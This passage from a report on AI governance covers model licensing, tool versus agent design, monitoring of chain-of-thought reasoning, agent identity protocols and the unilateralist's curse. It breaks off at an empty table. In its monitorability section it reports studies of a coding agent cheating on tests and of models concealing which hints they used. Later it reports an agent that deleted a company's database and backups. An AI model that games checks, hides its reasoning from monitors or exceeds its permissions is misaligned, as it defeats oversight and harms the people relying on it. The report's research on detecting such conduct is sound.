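The first gap is that a company can improve a model and let customers use it over the internet without sharing anything, because the GPL requires sharing only when someone receives a copy. The related Affero GPL closes this gap for programs by requiring anyone who offers a modified version over a network to offer its source code to the users. But it is unclear what the "source" of a model is, since fine-tuning a model requires only the weights, while rebuilding it also requires the data and the training code. A share-alike licence from the National University of Singapore (NUS) was drafted for models, and its definitions explicitly mention access through the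 web or an API. Such wording could extend the duty to share to hosted models, although it would still depend on a right that courts recognise.

No common copyleft licence requires a company to share a version that it uses only internally. In a takeoff driven by AI research, this may be the most important gap in these licences. A company could take a copyleft model, improve it greatly and use it to design the next generation without having to share the improved version. Competitors could also study a published model and train their own from scratch, because copyright does not protect methods.

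Copyleft also does not bind the copyright owner, who can publish one version on open terms and sell the next on closed ones. Linux avoids this because thousands of contributors own parts of it, and nobody could get them all to agree to a change. A single company usually trains a frontier model, so it could demand openness from everyone else and stop publishing its own models whenever it liked. To give up that freedom, it would need to make a binding promise about future models or let many outsiders own parts of the work.

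Where copyleft does apply, it treats safe and dangerous improvements alike. Suppose a security firm trains a copyleft model to find software flaws and supplies it to one bank. The firm must give the bank the right to modify the model and pass it on, so the bank could legally publish it. The firm would not have to publish the model, and if it kept the model in-house, it would not have to grant these rights to anyone. Copyleft thus gives a careful firm a reason to withhold dangerous improvements from everyone, including defenders who need them, while a careless firm would spread them further.

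Improvements to safety would spread in the same way, but they help only if people adopt them. A developer could try to require users to share only safety improvements, which would fit Bostrom's support for publishing safety methods. The developer would have to define a safety improvement precisely enough for a court to apply, and many methods for finding a model's weaknesses also help people exploit them. It would also have to persuade companies to accept this condition when they can download strong models under the MIT licence instead.

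## Separate tools or general agents, readable or hidden reasoning

The design of an AI system affects everyone who uses it, including people who ignore its licence. A developer can build one general agent or many systems with limited jobs. It can also have a model reason in ordinary language or in internal numbers that nobody can read. In both cases, the option that is easier for people to supervise may be slower or more expensive.

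### Many services instead of one agent

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, makes the best-known case for limited systems. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer, described "comprehensive AI services", a growing collection of systems that each perform a task for somebody. Earlier writers on superintelligence had often pictured a single agent that rewrites itself and pursues its own goals in the world.

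His argument starts with AI research, which includes tasks such as designing a network, writing code and running tests. AI can take over these tasks one at a time, and each one it takes over speeds up the rest. AI then helps to improve AI across a laboratory's whole set of tools instead of inside one system. One program might search for better network designs and another might test them, while people decide what to build. None of the programs needs a goal beyond its own task. Because the services these programs provide include developing new services, the collection could eventually do anything that a general agent could do.

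Translation is Drexler's example of a safe service. A translation system could draw on more knowledge of history, psychology and chemistry than any human translator has, and still only translate. He expected that training it to translate faster and better would narrow it further, because any computing it used for other things would be wasted. The system also does not need the machinery for building AI. Development is likewise separate from use in driverless cars. The manufacturer pools the experience of thousands of cars, trains a new version and can test it before any car receives it.

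This separation gives people several places to intervene. A developer can limit what information a component receives and what it remembers between tasks, and can have independently built systems check each other's proposals for faults. In cancer research, different systems could handle different parts of the work while doctors and regulators decide which trials to allow.

Drexler thought some danger would remain. He saw no sharp line between services and agents, and he warned that connected services might together behave like an agent that nobody had intended. He also thought people would probably build general agents eventually unless somebody prevented them. He hoped the world could already have powerful AI services for security and advice by then, so it would matter a great deal whether services or general agents came first.

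In slides for a January 2019 workshop, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, he called the model "mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive". He predicted that the industry would largely go this way, and he also recommended it. If services were as efficient as agents, as he believed, developers would keep building services even without a rule or promise to do so. Critics had already objected that developing so many separate systems could be expensive.

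### Aguirre's limits on autonomy

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, does not expect market forces alone to lead developers to build tools. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) distinguishes three properties of an AI system: autonomy, generality and intelligence. Aguirre wants governments to prevent developers from combining all three at or above the level of the most capable people, since such a system could replace people entirely. Tool AI does not combine all three at that level. The Go program AlphaGo, for example, is highly capable but narrow. Systems strong in two of the properties are more useful than systems strong in only one, and need more care.

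Under this proposal, developers could still combine tools into larger systems. The chapter *Engineering the future* describes composite systems in which no single component is close to human-level general AI and people make the key decisions. If a component acts by itself, its developer should state the probability that it will exceed its limits and justify the figure. A mathematical proof would be the strongest justification. Engineers can already prove simple properties of short programs, for example that a person can always shut the program down. Aguirre hopes AI will help them do the same for much larger programs, but nobody has done it for a frontier model.

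He proposes enforcing the boundary with caps on the computing power used to train and run a model. Developers who combine all three properties would also face strict liability, which means paying for harm even if they were not careless. He thinks people would lose "surprisingly little", although some medical advances would take longer.

The composite system is the weak point because, as a whole, it is both general and highly capable. Only its limited autonomy keeps it within Aguirre's boundary, and autonomy is the easiest of the three properties to add later. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, once described the difference between tools and agents as a single step. Both calculate the best action, but a tool displays it and an agent carries it out. In March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, an outside developer published Auto-GPT, a program that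 repeatedly fed the model's output back to it and let it use files and the web. Auto-GPT often got stuck, but it turned a model that answered questions into a crude agent without further training. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can do the same, whatever its developer intended.

### Why agents might displace tools

The writer Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that competition will favour agents even if tools are safer. His economic argument is that as AI gets faster, human checking takes up a larger share of the total time, so skipping it becomes a bigger advantage. If an AI system takes 60 minutes to do a job and a person then takes 6 minutes to check it, skipping the check saves only 9 per cent of the total time. If a later system does the job in 6 minutes, skipping the check halves the time. Once the job takes 36 seconds, a company that skips the check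 can finish 11 jobs in the time a rival that checks needs for one.

People may also stop being useful for checking an AI's work. In chess tournaments for teams of people and computers, the people originally chose most of the moves. Gwern writes that from around 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, and people's main contribution shrank to preparing the computer's openings. He accepts that laws and the fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, but he expects the pressure to adopt them to continue.

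Drexler's partial answer is that speed decides the outcome in missile defence or high-frequency trading, but a company or government choosing a strategy usually has time to think. A system that can make an excellent decision can also offer people a list of excellent options. People can also approve in advance a plan that allows quick reactions. In the example above, if people check only one job in 20, they add an average of 18 seconds per job, and the reckless company is then only 1.5 times as fast. But this works only if somebody can tell which jobs need checking.

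Gwern also argues that acting makes AI more intelligent. An agent can choose which data to learn from, how long to think about a problem and which outside programs to use. It can also decline to act, so with enough experience it should do at least as well as a tool. But Gwern uses "action" broadly enough to include a network's choice of which part of a sentence to concentrate on. A translation service can make that choice without any goal beyond translation, so bounded services can get much of the gain too.

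The forum post *Tools want to become agents* adds that the tool itself is one of its owner's most useful resources. If the owner asks for the best plan, the plan may well involve letting the tool act. The owner can refuse, but then has to accept a worse plan.

### How agents have spread

Events since 2025 have mostly supported Gwern's economic argument. AI companies informally called 2025 the "year of the agent", as Aguirre noted that March. Anthropic said that Claude Code, an agent that edits files and runs programs for its user, was earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year by November, six months after its general release. By May 2026, most of Anthropic's own new code came from AI. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains that developers build agents because customers want them, and suggests that training AI to be more effective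 tends to make it behave more like an agent anyway.

Agents have spread unevenly. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2025*, a survey published that November, 23 per cent of respondents said their organisations were expanding the use of agents somewhere in the business, but no more than 10 per cent said so for any single function, such as marketing. Programming suits agents especially well, because automatic tests catch many errors and a programmer can usually undo a bad change. The forces that Gwern expected to slow agents down are stronger in hospitals, where staff can't undo a wrong dose.

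The evidence on intelligence is more mixed. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, had raised one model's score on a difficult mathematics competition from 15.6 to 71 per cent. This supports Gwern's view that systems learn a lot from the results of their own attempts. But the model had already learned from a huge amount of text, and it was solving set problems, so the result does not show that a capable system needs broad goals in the world.

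Drexler was partly right. His claim that agents offered no compelling value was mainly about self-modifying systems, and the agents now on sale do not rewrite their own weights as they work. Companies develop, test and release new versions, much as he described, and AI research is speeding up as developers automate many separate tasks. But he expected developers to build broad abilities by combining specialized components. Instead, one general model now translates, programs and plans. A developer can spread the cost of a huge training run over all those uses. If it sold only narrow services, it would probably lose many customers to rivals whose agents could do a whole job.

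Switching from AI agents back to tools may be harder than switching from tools to agents. A company that uses tools can adopt agents by giving the software more permissions. After relying on agents for several years, however, it may no longer employ anyone who can do the work or judge it, so it would have to hire and train people before returning to tools. Keeping people in charge of important decisions therefore preserves skills the company might need later, even if their checks rarely catch anything.

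### Reasoning that people can read

People can supervise both tools and agents better if they can see how the systems reach their conclusions. A language model writes one token at a time and does a limited amount of calculation for each. Hard problems need more, so developers train models to write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Each step becomes input for the next, so the model can use the text as working memory. If a long calculation has to pass through the text, a person or another AI system can read part of it. The calculation behind each token remains hidden, and the model may solve an easy problem without writing down the steps that mattered.

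In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues describe the opportunity to monitor models by reading their written reasoning. More than 40 researchers signed the paper, from organisations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Monitorability is how well a reader can tell from the reasoning what a model is doing. Korbak and colleagues expected it to be highest on hard tasks, which models cannot do without writing out their reasoning, although models that learned from human language also tend to write it out when they don't need to.

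Korbak and colleagues called the opportunity to monitor models' written reasoning fragile. Developers might lose it by greatly scaling up training that rewards only correct results, by training models to produce reasoning that looks good, or by adopting an architecture that does not reason in words. The researchers asked developers to measure how well each model's reasoning can be monitored, publish the results, and consider them when deciding how to train models and whether to release them.

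Two studies show that models' written reasoning can be very informative but is incomplete. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI studied a coding agent that sometimes cheated on its tests. A monitoring model that read the agent's reasoning caught 95 per cent of the cheating, compared with 60 per cent for one that saw only its actions. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with hints. When the hints changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answers, the model mentioned them only 25 per cent of the time on average. These results are compatible because using a hint takes little reasoning, while cheating on a programming task usually takes several steps.

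In September 2026, OpenAI stated that monitorability had fallen in GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model. The decline shows that developers cannot assume the next generation will be as easy to monitor as the last. It does not by itself establish that the model reasons in hidden numbers, since a more capable model may need to write down less for the same task. By publishing the decline, as Korbak and colleagues had asked developers to do, OpenAI let outsiders see it. Monitorability will last only if someone is also prepared to change or delay a model because of such a result.

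### The pull towards hidden reasoning

Words carry much less information than a model's internal state can. A model that chooses from 100,000 possible tokens conveys at most about 17 bits with each one. The internal state behind that choice might consist of 4,000 numbers of 16 bits each, or 64,000 bits. Much of that capacity may be unused, but only the chosen token goes back to the start of the next round of calculation. Writing also limits the model to one wording, while the internal state could represent several possibilities at once.

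In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024), Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, mostly at Meta, had a small model reason by feeding its internal state straight back into itself instead of writing out its reasoning. Compared with written reasoning, this hidden reasoning raised accuracy on logic puzzles that required planning from 77.5 to 97 per cent and cut the number of steps from 49 to about 14. On school mathematics it cut the steps from 25 to 8, but accuracy fell from 43 to 34 per cent.

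Written reasoning has commercial advantages. Developers can train on explanations that people have already written, and programmers can find a fault more easily when they can read the steps that led to it. Hidden reasoning is also harder to train efficiently, because each internal state depends on the one before. These advantages may keep reasoning readable for some time even if no rule requires it. They would matter less if a developer got much better results from hidden reasoning at the same price.

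Even with today's architectures, making reasoning more readable can require more computing. In *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. A developer could sometimes replace a large model with a smaller one that reasoned for longer, keeping the same ability and getting more readable reasoning, but this would use more computing. The researchers called the extra computing a "monitorability tax".

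Readable reasoning could outlast a single model if other people came to depend on it. Banks might build their monitoring around it, or accident investigators might require a record of it. A developer that switched to hidden reasoning would then lose customers or have to offer them an equally useful record. If no one depended on readable reasoning, the developer could drop it with any new model.

### Nine ways to tilt the odds

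The conflict between readability and performance is older than today's models. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) wanted AI systems that could inspect one another's knowledge and correct any whose behaviour became dangerous. That would be easiest if each system stored its knowledge as explicit logical statements, but they noted that most researchers doubted such systems could reach human-level ability with a feasible amount of computing. Their own open-source project, OpenCog, combined explicit logic with less readable networks.

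Goertzel and Pitt thought nobody could guarantee that a very advanced AI would be friendly to people, so they proposed nine ways to improve the odds. A proof of friendliness would need a mathematical definition of friendliness, and probably of the world in which the system acted. The proofs Aguirre wants are more modest, since "a person can shut this down" is far easier to define than "this is good for humanity".

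| Proposal | Is it a design choice? | Has anyone tried it? |
|---|---|---|
| Build in the capacity for several kinds of ethical knowledge | Yes | OpenCog's design included it; current models learn about ethics without separate parts for each kind |
| Teach ethics through examples and interaction, in stages | Partly, as a choice about training | Yes, with human feedback and written principles, but rarely in stages |
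| Give the system a stable hierarchy of goals | Yes | OpenCog tested simple goals; current models learn which instructions take priority |
| Keep early self-improvement slow and involve people | Partly | People are still involved, but the work has sped up |
| Connect the system closely to the internet and its users | Yes | Yes, widely |
| Help people with opposing views find agreement | No, it concerns tools for public debate | Yes, in experiments |
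| Create a community of AI systems that correct one another | Yes | Partly, where one model checks another |
| Advance AI and the theory of its ethics together | No, it concerns research policy | Partly, but AI development does not wait for the theory |
| Develop advanced AI sooner | No, it concerns timing | Yes, but nobody can compare the result with a later start |

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to help write principles for a model, which resembles Goertzel and Pitt's proposal to gather human values over the internet. The pair also imagined AI systems moderating debates between opposing groups. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested something similar in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), where British participants preferred an AI system's summary of their group's views to one by a human mediator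 56 per cent of the time. Neither experiment shows that a much more powerful AI would be safe, and Goertzel and Pitt admitted that nobody could estimate how much their proposals would change the odds.

They argued for building advanced AI sooner because the same ideas would produce slower progress on the computers of 2012 than on later ones, giving the theory of AI ethics more time to keep up. But the leading companies later made their fastest progress with large neural networks, and OpenCog had little influence on them. A careful design can steer a takeoff only if developers use it, or at least copy the relevant parts.

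### Who accepts the cost

Drexler hoped that a safer design would require no sacrifice, but the other proposals all require one. Goertzel and Pitt accepted slower self-improvement, Aguirre accepts that cures will arrive later, and readable reasoning may need extra computing. A design that performs worse will last only if buyers still prefer it, rules require it, or rivals accept the same disadvantage.

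Buyers will pay more for a safer design if it protects them from losses of their own. Suppose a job costs $12 from an agent with strict limits and $10 from an unrestricted one. The unrestricted agent does $5,000 of damage once in every 1,000 jobs, or $5 per job on average. The limited agent does the same damage once in every 5,000 jobs, or $1 per job. A customer who bears all the damage pays $13 in total for the limited agent and $15 for the unrestricted one, so the limited agent is the better deal even if no rule requires it. If strangers bear half the damage, each agent costs the customer $12.50. If they bear more than half, the customer saves money by choosing the unrestricted agent, even though it does more harm overall.

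Strict liability would make the developer pay for strangers' losses, so the developer would have to charge more for the unrestricted agent. Liability would work less well for a disaster so large that the developer could never pay for it. Readable reasoning is also hard for customers to price, because much of its value lies in revealing faults that nobody has found yet.

When a company has rivals, even a small extra cost can lose it a contract. In the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues, precautions always slow a team down, and a close rival gives it a reason to skip them. A design can avoid this problem if it prevents costly accidents, but not if it mainly protects outsiders.

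Human checks can also take up a larger share of the total time after everyone has accepted them. In the earlier example, a 6-minute check took up 9 per cent of the total time with the first system and 91 per cent with the fastest. A rule that required a person to check every job would come under much more pressure as AI improved. Requiring approval only for actions nobody could undo, such as deleting a company's only copy of its records, would take far less time and would be more likely to last.

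## Standards for how AI agents connect and identify themselves

A rule requiring human approval for certain actions works only if a bank or shop can tell that an agent is acting, for whom, and with what permission. That depends largely on the protocols that connect agents to other systems. A protocol can outlast many models, because anyone who changes it on their own can no longer connect with those who still use the old version.

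Two protocols are especially important in late 2026. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools and data, while Agent2Agent (A2A) connects agents to one another.

### How an agent places an order

Suppose a baker asks her agent to buy 20 sacks of flour from a wholesaler. The wholesaler runs an MCP server, a program that lets agents use its ordering system. The agent requests a list of the server's tools and finds one that places orders. The list describes the information each tool needs and may warn that a tool can delete records.

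Next, the agent needs permission. It can send the baker to a login page, where she might allow it to place orders but not to change the delivery address. The agent then receives an access token, a digital pass that it attaches to its requests, and never sees her password. This method, OAuth, was already common on the web. The token connects the agent to the baker's account and limits what it can do, and the wholesaler can cancel the token. If the agent logged in with her password instead, it could do everything she can, and the wholesaler could not tell the agent from the baker.

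The agent now sends the product and quantity. In the July 2026 version of MCP, each request also carries the name and version of the program that sent it, such as "my-app" and "1.0" in a sample request from Model Context Protocol (2026). A program could give a false name, and even its real name would not reveal who is responsible for the order, so the wholesaler has to rely on the baker's account for that.

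Finally, the wholesaler's system places the order and may record it. According to *The 2026-07-28 MCP Specification*, MCP now has standard labels that help engineers trace a request through several systems. The companies that run those systems still decide what to record and how long to keep it.

The order is harder to trace if the baker's agent passes the job to another company's purchasing agent through A2A. The purchasing agent has an Agent Card, a file that lists its name, skills, address and accepted login methods. *A2ABreak* (2026), a security analysis of the protocol, points out that the card contains only the agent's own claims, that signing it is optional, and that each agent authenticates only to the next one in the chain. If the purchasing agent passes the order to a third agent, the wholesaler can check who runs that agent but may have no proof that the baker exists.

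### Security that came later

Anthropic released MCP in November 2024 under the MIT licence. Google introduced A2A in April 2025 under Apache 2.0 and gave it to the Linux Foundation that June. In December 2025 Anthropic transferred MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new Linux Foundation body it co-founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block. Rivals could therefore adopt either protocol without paying the company that created it or leaving that company in sole control.

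In July 2026, Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* reported more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's software development kits, four times as many as at the start of the year. Automated systems download the same kits repeatedly, so the number of users is certainly far smaller. Google launched A2A with the support of more than 50 companies, but that doesn't show how much those companies use it.

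The first Model Context Protocol (2024) specification set out principles for consent and privacy but stated that the protocol could not enforce them, and it told developers to build their own controls. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) explains that MCP was originally designed for a single application communicating with a program on the same computer, where the user had already logged in. That design became inadequate when agents began using MCP to reach other companies' systems over the internet.

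The changelogs of the Model Context Protocol (2025) show that engineers started to fill the gap within four months:

| MCP version | Main security changes |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | Developers must build their own consent and access controls |
| March 2025 | Permission through OAuth; labels for tools that only read data or can destroy it |
| June 2025 | Protection against malicious servers that try to obtain access tokens |
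| November 2025 | Servers can request extra permissions when an agent needs them |
| July 2026 | Stricter permission checks; standard labels for tracing requests |

The Model Context Protocol added authorisation far sooner than email, which took decades to add authentication. But the protocol's November 2025 specification (Model Context Protocol, 2025) still made authorisation optional, so a server could follow the standard and accept requests from anyone. A2A, which Google designed for agents at different companies, supported standard login methods from the start and added signed cards in July 2025.

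The Coalition for Secure AI (2026), an industry group, listed almost forty threats to systems that use MCP and reported that data leaks had already occurred. Some of these threats also exist in older software, so a better first version of the protocol would not have prevented all of them.

### Proposals for agent infrastructure

In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) propose building more safeguards outside the agent. They compare training an agent to behave well with teaching people to drive, and their proposals with traffic lights and speed cameras. Such safeguards could restrain an open-weight model whose owner has removed its refusals, because other people's systems can still reject its requests.

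They describe nine kinds of infrastructure, which the flour order can illustrate:

| Purpose | Proposal | Use in the flour order |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute actions | Identity binding | Links the agent to the baker or her company |
| | Certification | Lets an auditor confirm that a person regularly reviews the agent's actions |
| | Agent ID | Identifies this running copy of the agent and any helpers it creates |
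| Shape interactions | Agent channel | Gives agents a separate entrance that the wholesaler can close without shutting out people |
| | Oversight layer | Pauses an unusual order until someone approves it |
| | Communication protocol | Lets the baker's agent negotiate with the wholesaler's |
| | Commitment device | Holds the payment until the flour arrives |
| Detect and undo harm | Incident reporting | Lets the wholesaler report a faulty agent |
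| | Rollback | Cancels the order |

Agent IDs depend much more on early agreement than oversight layers or rollbacks do, because an ID is useful only if other companies recognise it, while the other two are useful even if only one company has them. Agent channels may also be urgent, because agents' incentive to use them weakens as they get better at using websites made for people.

Certification could even make matters worse if the certifier is careless. Chan and colleagues cite a 2009 study of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy practices. Sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one.

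### When the order is wrong

Suppose the agent orders 200 sacks instead of 20. At $30 a sack, the bill is $6,000 instead of $600. If the agent used the baker's password, the wholesaler sees an ordinary order from her account. The wholesaler cannot tell whether the agent made a mistake, a thief stole the password or the baker changed her mind. It can suspend the account, but that also stops the baker from ordering.

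Now suppose the agent has its own identifier, which a trusted registry links to the bakery, and a token that limits each order to $1,000. The wholesaler's system would reject the $6,000 order. If the baker had set no limit, the order would go through, but the wholesaler would know whom to contact. It could block this agent and still let her order by phone. A reliable record of her instructions could also show that she had asked for 20 sacks, which would help her if she sought compensation from the agent's developer.

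The identifier does not determine who pays when an agent's order goes wrong. In Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*, the payments lawyer Judie Rinearson says that legal protection against fraudulent purchases by agents currently comes from credit card rules. Those rules fit a stolen card better than a mistake by an agent the baker chose to use. If the wholesaler let customers cancel agents' orders freely, it would struggle to predict demand, and customers would have less reason to supervise their agents. Chan and colleagues suggest that insurance could preserve users' reason to supervise by leaving them to pay part of the cost.

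Limits on what an agent may do can matter more than knowing which agent did it. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* reports that in May an agent at the software company PocketOS deleted an entire working database and its backups. PocketOS knew whose agent it was, but the company's chief executive said the agent had blanket permission to delete things without asking.

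Asking for approval at every step is a poor substitute for such limits. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warned in August 2026 that people who receive too many requests may approve them without reading them, according to @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*. In the alternative NIST described, people approve a "flight plan" beforehand and the system stops an agent that departs from it. For example, the baker could approve up to 30 sacks a week from two named suppliers and hear from the agent only if it needed something else.

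### NIST's work on agent identity

NIST launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. That month, in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked the public basic questions, including what information an agent's identity should contain and whether the identity should be permanent or last for a single task. They planned to begin with agents inside companies and left out unknown outside agents, which are the harder case for a wholesaler on the open internet.

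NIST received more than 600 responses and extended the work to consumers' agents. In October it published ten design principles, which Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises. Each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and as little access as possible for as short a time as possible. A record the agent cannot alter should show what it did. NIST acknowledges that existing standards do not fully meet all ten principles. It has no power to make private companies follow the principles.

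Other standards bodies are also at an early stage. *AI Identity*, a review from April 2026, notes that MCP deliberately leaves out identity and that A2A leaves decisions about identity and permission to other protocols. A draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains many of the internet's standards, combined existing methods but still had unwritten sections on security.

### Whether to settle the standards now

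The case for acting early is that a few engineers can still change the main protocols and software kits before millions of systems depend on their details. Chan and colleagues warn that a flawed protocol could later be as hard to replace as the internet's unauthenticated routing system.

MCP's history suggests that a standard can still change even with hundreds of millions of monthly downloads. The July 2026 version removed sessions, in which a server keeps track of a series of requests as one conversation, and marked three core features for retirement. WorkOS (2026), a company that sells login software, notes that developers had ten weeks to test the changes before the final version. But server operators had reason to accept that version, which made large services easier to run. Verifying who is responsible for each agent would cost them money, while much of the benefit would go to other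 people, so they might resist that change much more strongly.

The case for waiting is that nobody yet knows enough to choose the right design. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity work, told the Authenticate 2026 conference that standards are normally much more mature when his group begins such a project. If MCP's designers had settled on an identity system in 2024, they would probably have designed it for programs on one computer. An identity attached to a session would have needed replacing less than two years later.

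An identifier could also be used for surveillance. If a person's agent used the same identifier everywhere, companies could combine their records of what it had bought, read and asked. Chan and colleagues warn that less anonymity could endanger people and discourage whistleblowers. They suggest a trusted intermediary could hold the person's name and reveal it only when necessary, much as internet providers identify customers in criminal investigations.

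But such an intermediary would be an attractive target. Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026) describes an attack in which foreign hackers used a stolen signing key to forge access tokens and steal more than 60,000 emails from one US government agency.

*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes a way to trace agents without registering them all. If a website's operator suspects an agent of causing harm, the site shows the agent distinctive text, and the company that provides the agent searches its records for the customer whose agent received it. In tests, this worked almost perfectly when nobody tried to evade it, and a version that survives paraphrasing still worked well when people tried. But the method relies on the provider's records, so it would not identify someone who ran an open-weight model on a private computer.

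Compulsory identifiers could also strengthen the largest companies, because a dominant developer could refuse to recognise its rivals' identifiers. Someone running their own model might then be unable to get an identifier that large shops accept, and so lose some of the independence that open weights offer. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) describes an alternative, EIP-8004, that keeps agents' identity records on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single company controls. But a blockchain address does not by itself show who is legally responsible for an agent.

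Identifiers will also do little to stop an intruder who never asks for permission. Biometric Update's *Agents are going rogue* describes the first data breach reported to Spain's data protection agency in which an AI agent allegedly carried out the attack. The agent found weaknesses that let it log in, then altered personal data and gained access to invoices.

These objections are strongest against a single compulsory identifier for every purpose. Standards bodies could instead agree now on how an agent proves who is responsible for it, and on how to replace that method later. Each service could then decide when to ask for proof. A wholesaler might require it for a $6,000 order but not for a look at the price list. MCP requests already have a field for extra information that could carry the proof. Agreeing on a format would take little effort, but few developers may use it until a company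 or government that they cannot easily ignore requires it.

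## Whether one developer or government can make the choice alone

A single developer can make a model public by uploading it, whereas an identity standard for agents works only if many companies adopt it. Suppose ten developers can each build a model with the same dangerous ability, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of publishing it. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. If one developer rules out publishing its model, the chance falls only to about 61 per cent, because the other nine might still publish theirs. If all ten instead halved their chances of publishing, it would fall from 65 to about 40 per cent.

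This calculation assumes that the developers decide independently. In practice they see many of the same test results and watch what their rivals do. If they always made the same decision, the chance of publication would stay at 10 per cent however many developers there were. But watching rivals can make publication more likely, because a developer that expects another to publish soon will see little harm in publishing first.

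### The unilateralist's curse

Too many dangerous models could come out even if every developer cared only about the common good. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse*, show why with a simple model. Publishing has a true value *V*, which is negative if it does more harm than good. Nobody knows *V*. Each of *N* developers makes an estimate that is wrong by a random amount, too high as often as too low, and publishes if the estimate is above zero. If *F*(*x*) is the chance that an error is below *x*, then

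chance that somebody publishes = 1 − [*F*(−*V*)]ᴺ

Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and publishing would be moderately harmful, with *V* = −1. A single developer would publish by mistake 16 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one developer does so rises to 50 per cent with four developers and 82 per cent with ten. The outcome depends on the most optimistic estimate, which is usually too high when there are many estimates. Auctions have the same problem, known as the winner's curse, because the highest bidder has often overestimated the item's value.

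One of the paper's historical examples is Thomas Austin, who imported a dozen or two wild rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done so earlier. Austin reportedly thought that a few rabbits could do little harm, but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

A developer can correct for the curse by asking what it should believe if everyone else has looked at the same question and decided against publishing. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how much higher its standard should be if harmful and beneficial releases are equally common. A lone developer should publish whenever its estimate is above 0, but two developers should each require at least 0.54, and four should each require 1. With four developers, the higher standard cuts the chance of publishing the harmful model above from 50 to 9 per cent. A model that would do as much good (*V* = 1) would still come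 out 94 per cent of the time, down from almost 100 per cent, because if one developer holds it back, any of the other three can still publish it.

The forum post *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that the unilateralist's curse mainly affects people who ignore it, rather than every group. But to correct for the curse, each developer must know roughly how many others face the same choice and how reliable their estimates are. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can usually do this calculation, so they suggest the simpler remedies of sharing evidence or letting a group or institution decide, even if some developers still disagree with the decision. In the model, letting one arbitrarily chosen person decide, such as the tallest, would also remove the bias, because one person's mistakes are as likely to be too cautious as too bold.

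A developer has most reason to defer if the other developers have seen the same evidence, want what is best for everyone and have chosen not to publish. It has less reason if it knows something they do not, or if they are holding back to protect their sales. But developers should not each have a veto. If all ten had to agree before any could publish, the most pessimistic developer would decide, and useful models would stay private too often.

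Past experience doesn't clearly support deferring to the majority either. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a critical reply to Bostrom and colleagues, points out that they concede this despite advising people to conform. In the late 1970s, staff at an American magazine, *The Progressive*, worked out the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb and published it, although the four governments thought to know it had all kept it secret. Bostrom and colleagues thought it was perhaps too soon to say whether the magazine was wrong. Some valuable changes began with a person who ignored the majority. But a person who acts alone can often stop if the results are bad, whereas a developer can't take back weights it has published.

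### How much time withholding buys

A developer that withholds an ability may delay when it becomes public, even if somebody else will eventually release it. The length of the delay depends on how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones.

Epoch AI measured how far open-weight models lagged behind the world's best model from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the open-weight model with the highest score on its capabilities index and found the last date on which the world's best model was not significantly better. The lag averaged four months, compared with three months in Epoch AI's earlier estimate for January 2023 to October 2025. The test favours open models, because an open model needs to beat the older closed one in only 5 per cent of simulated reruns of the scores. If the open model had to have the higher score outright, the lag in 2026 would be six months.

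Open models may lag further behind closed ones than public tests show. They tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones. Developers of closed models also do not always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, gives more specific evidence on hacking. It compares two Chinese open-weight models with older closed ones. On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months earlier. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got about as far as a model released almost seven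 months earlier. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of this kind. The simulated networks had no active defenders, and the testers made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, reported a longer lag for DeepSeek's V4 Pro, which it put about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI, 2026). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives the newest figure, which is from October and covers only hacking.

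| Measurement | Subject | Lag |
|---|---|---|
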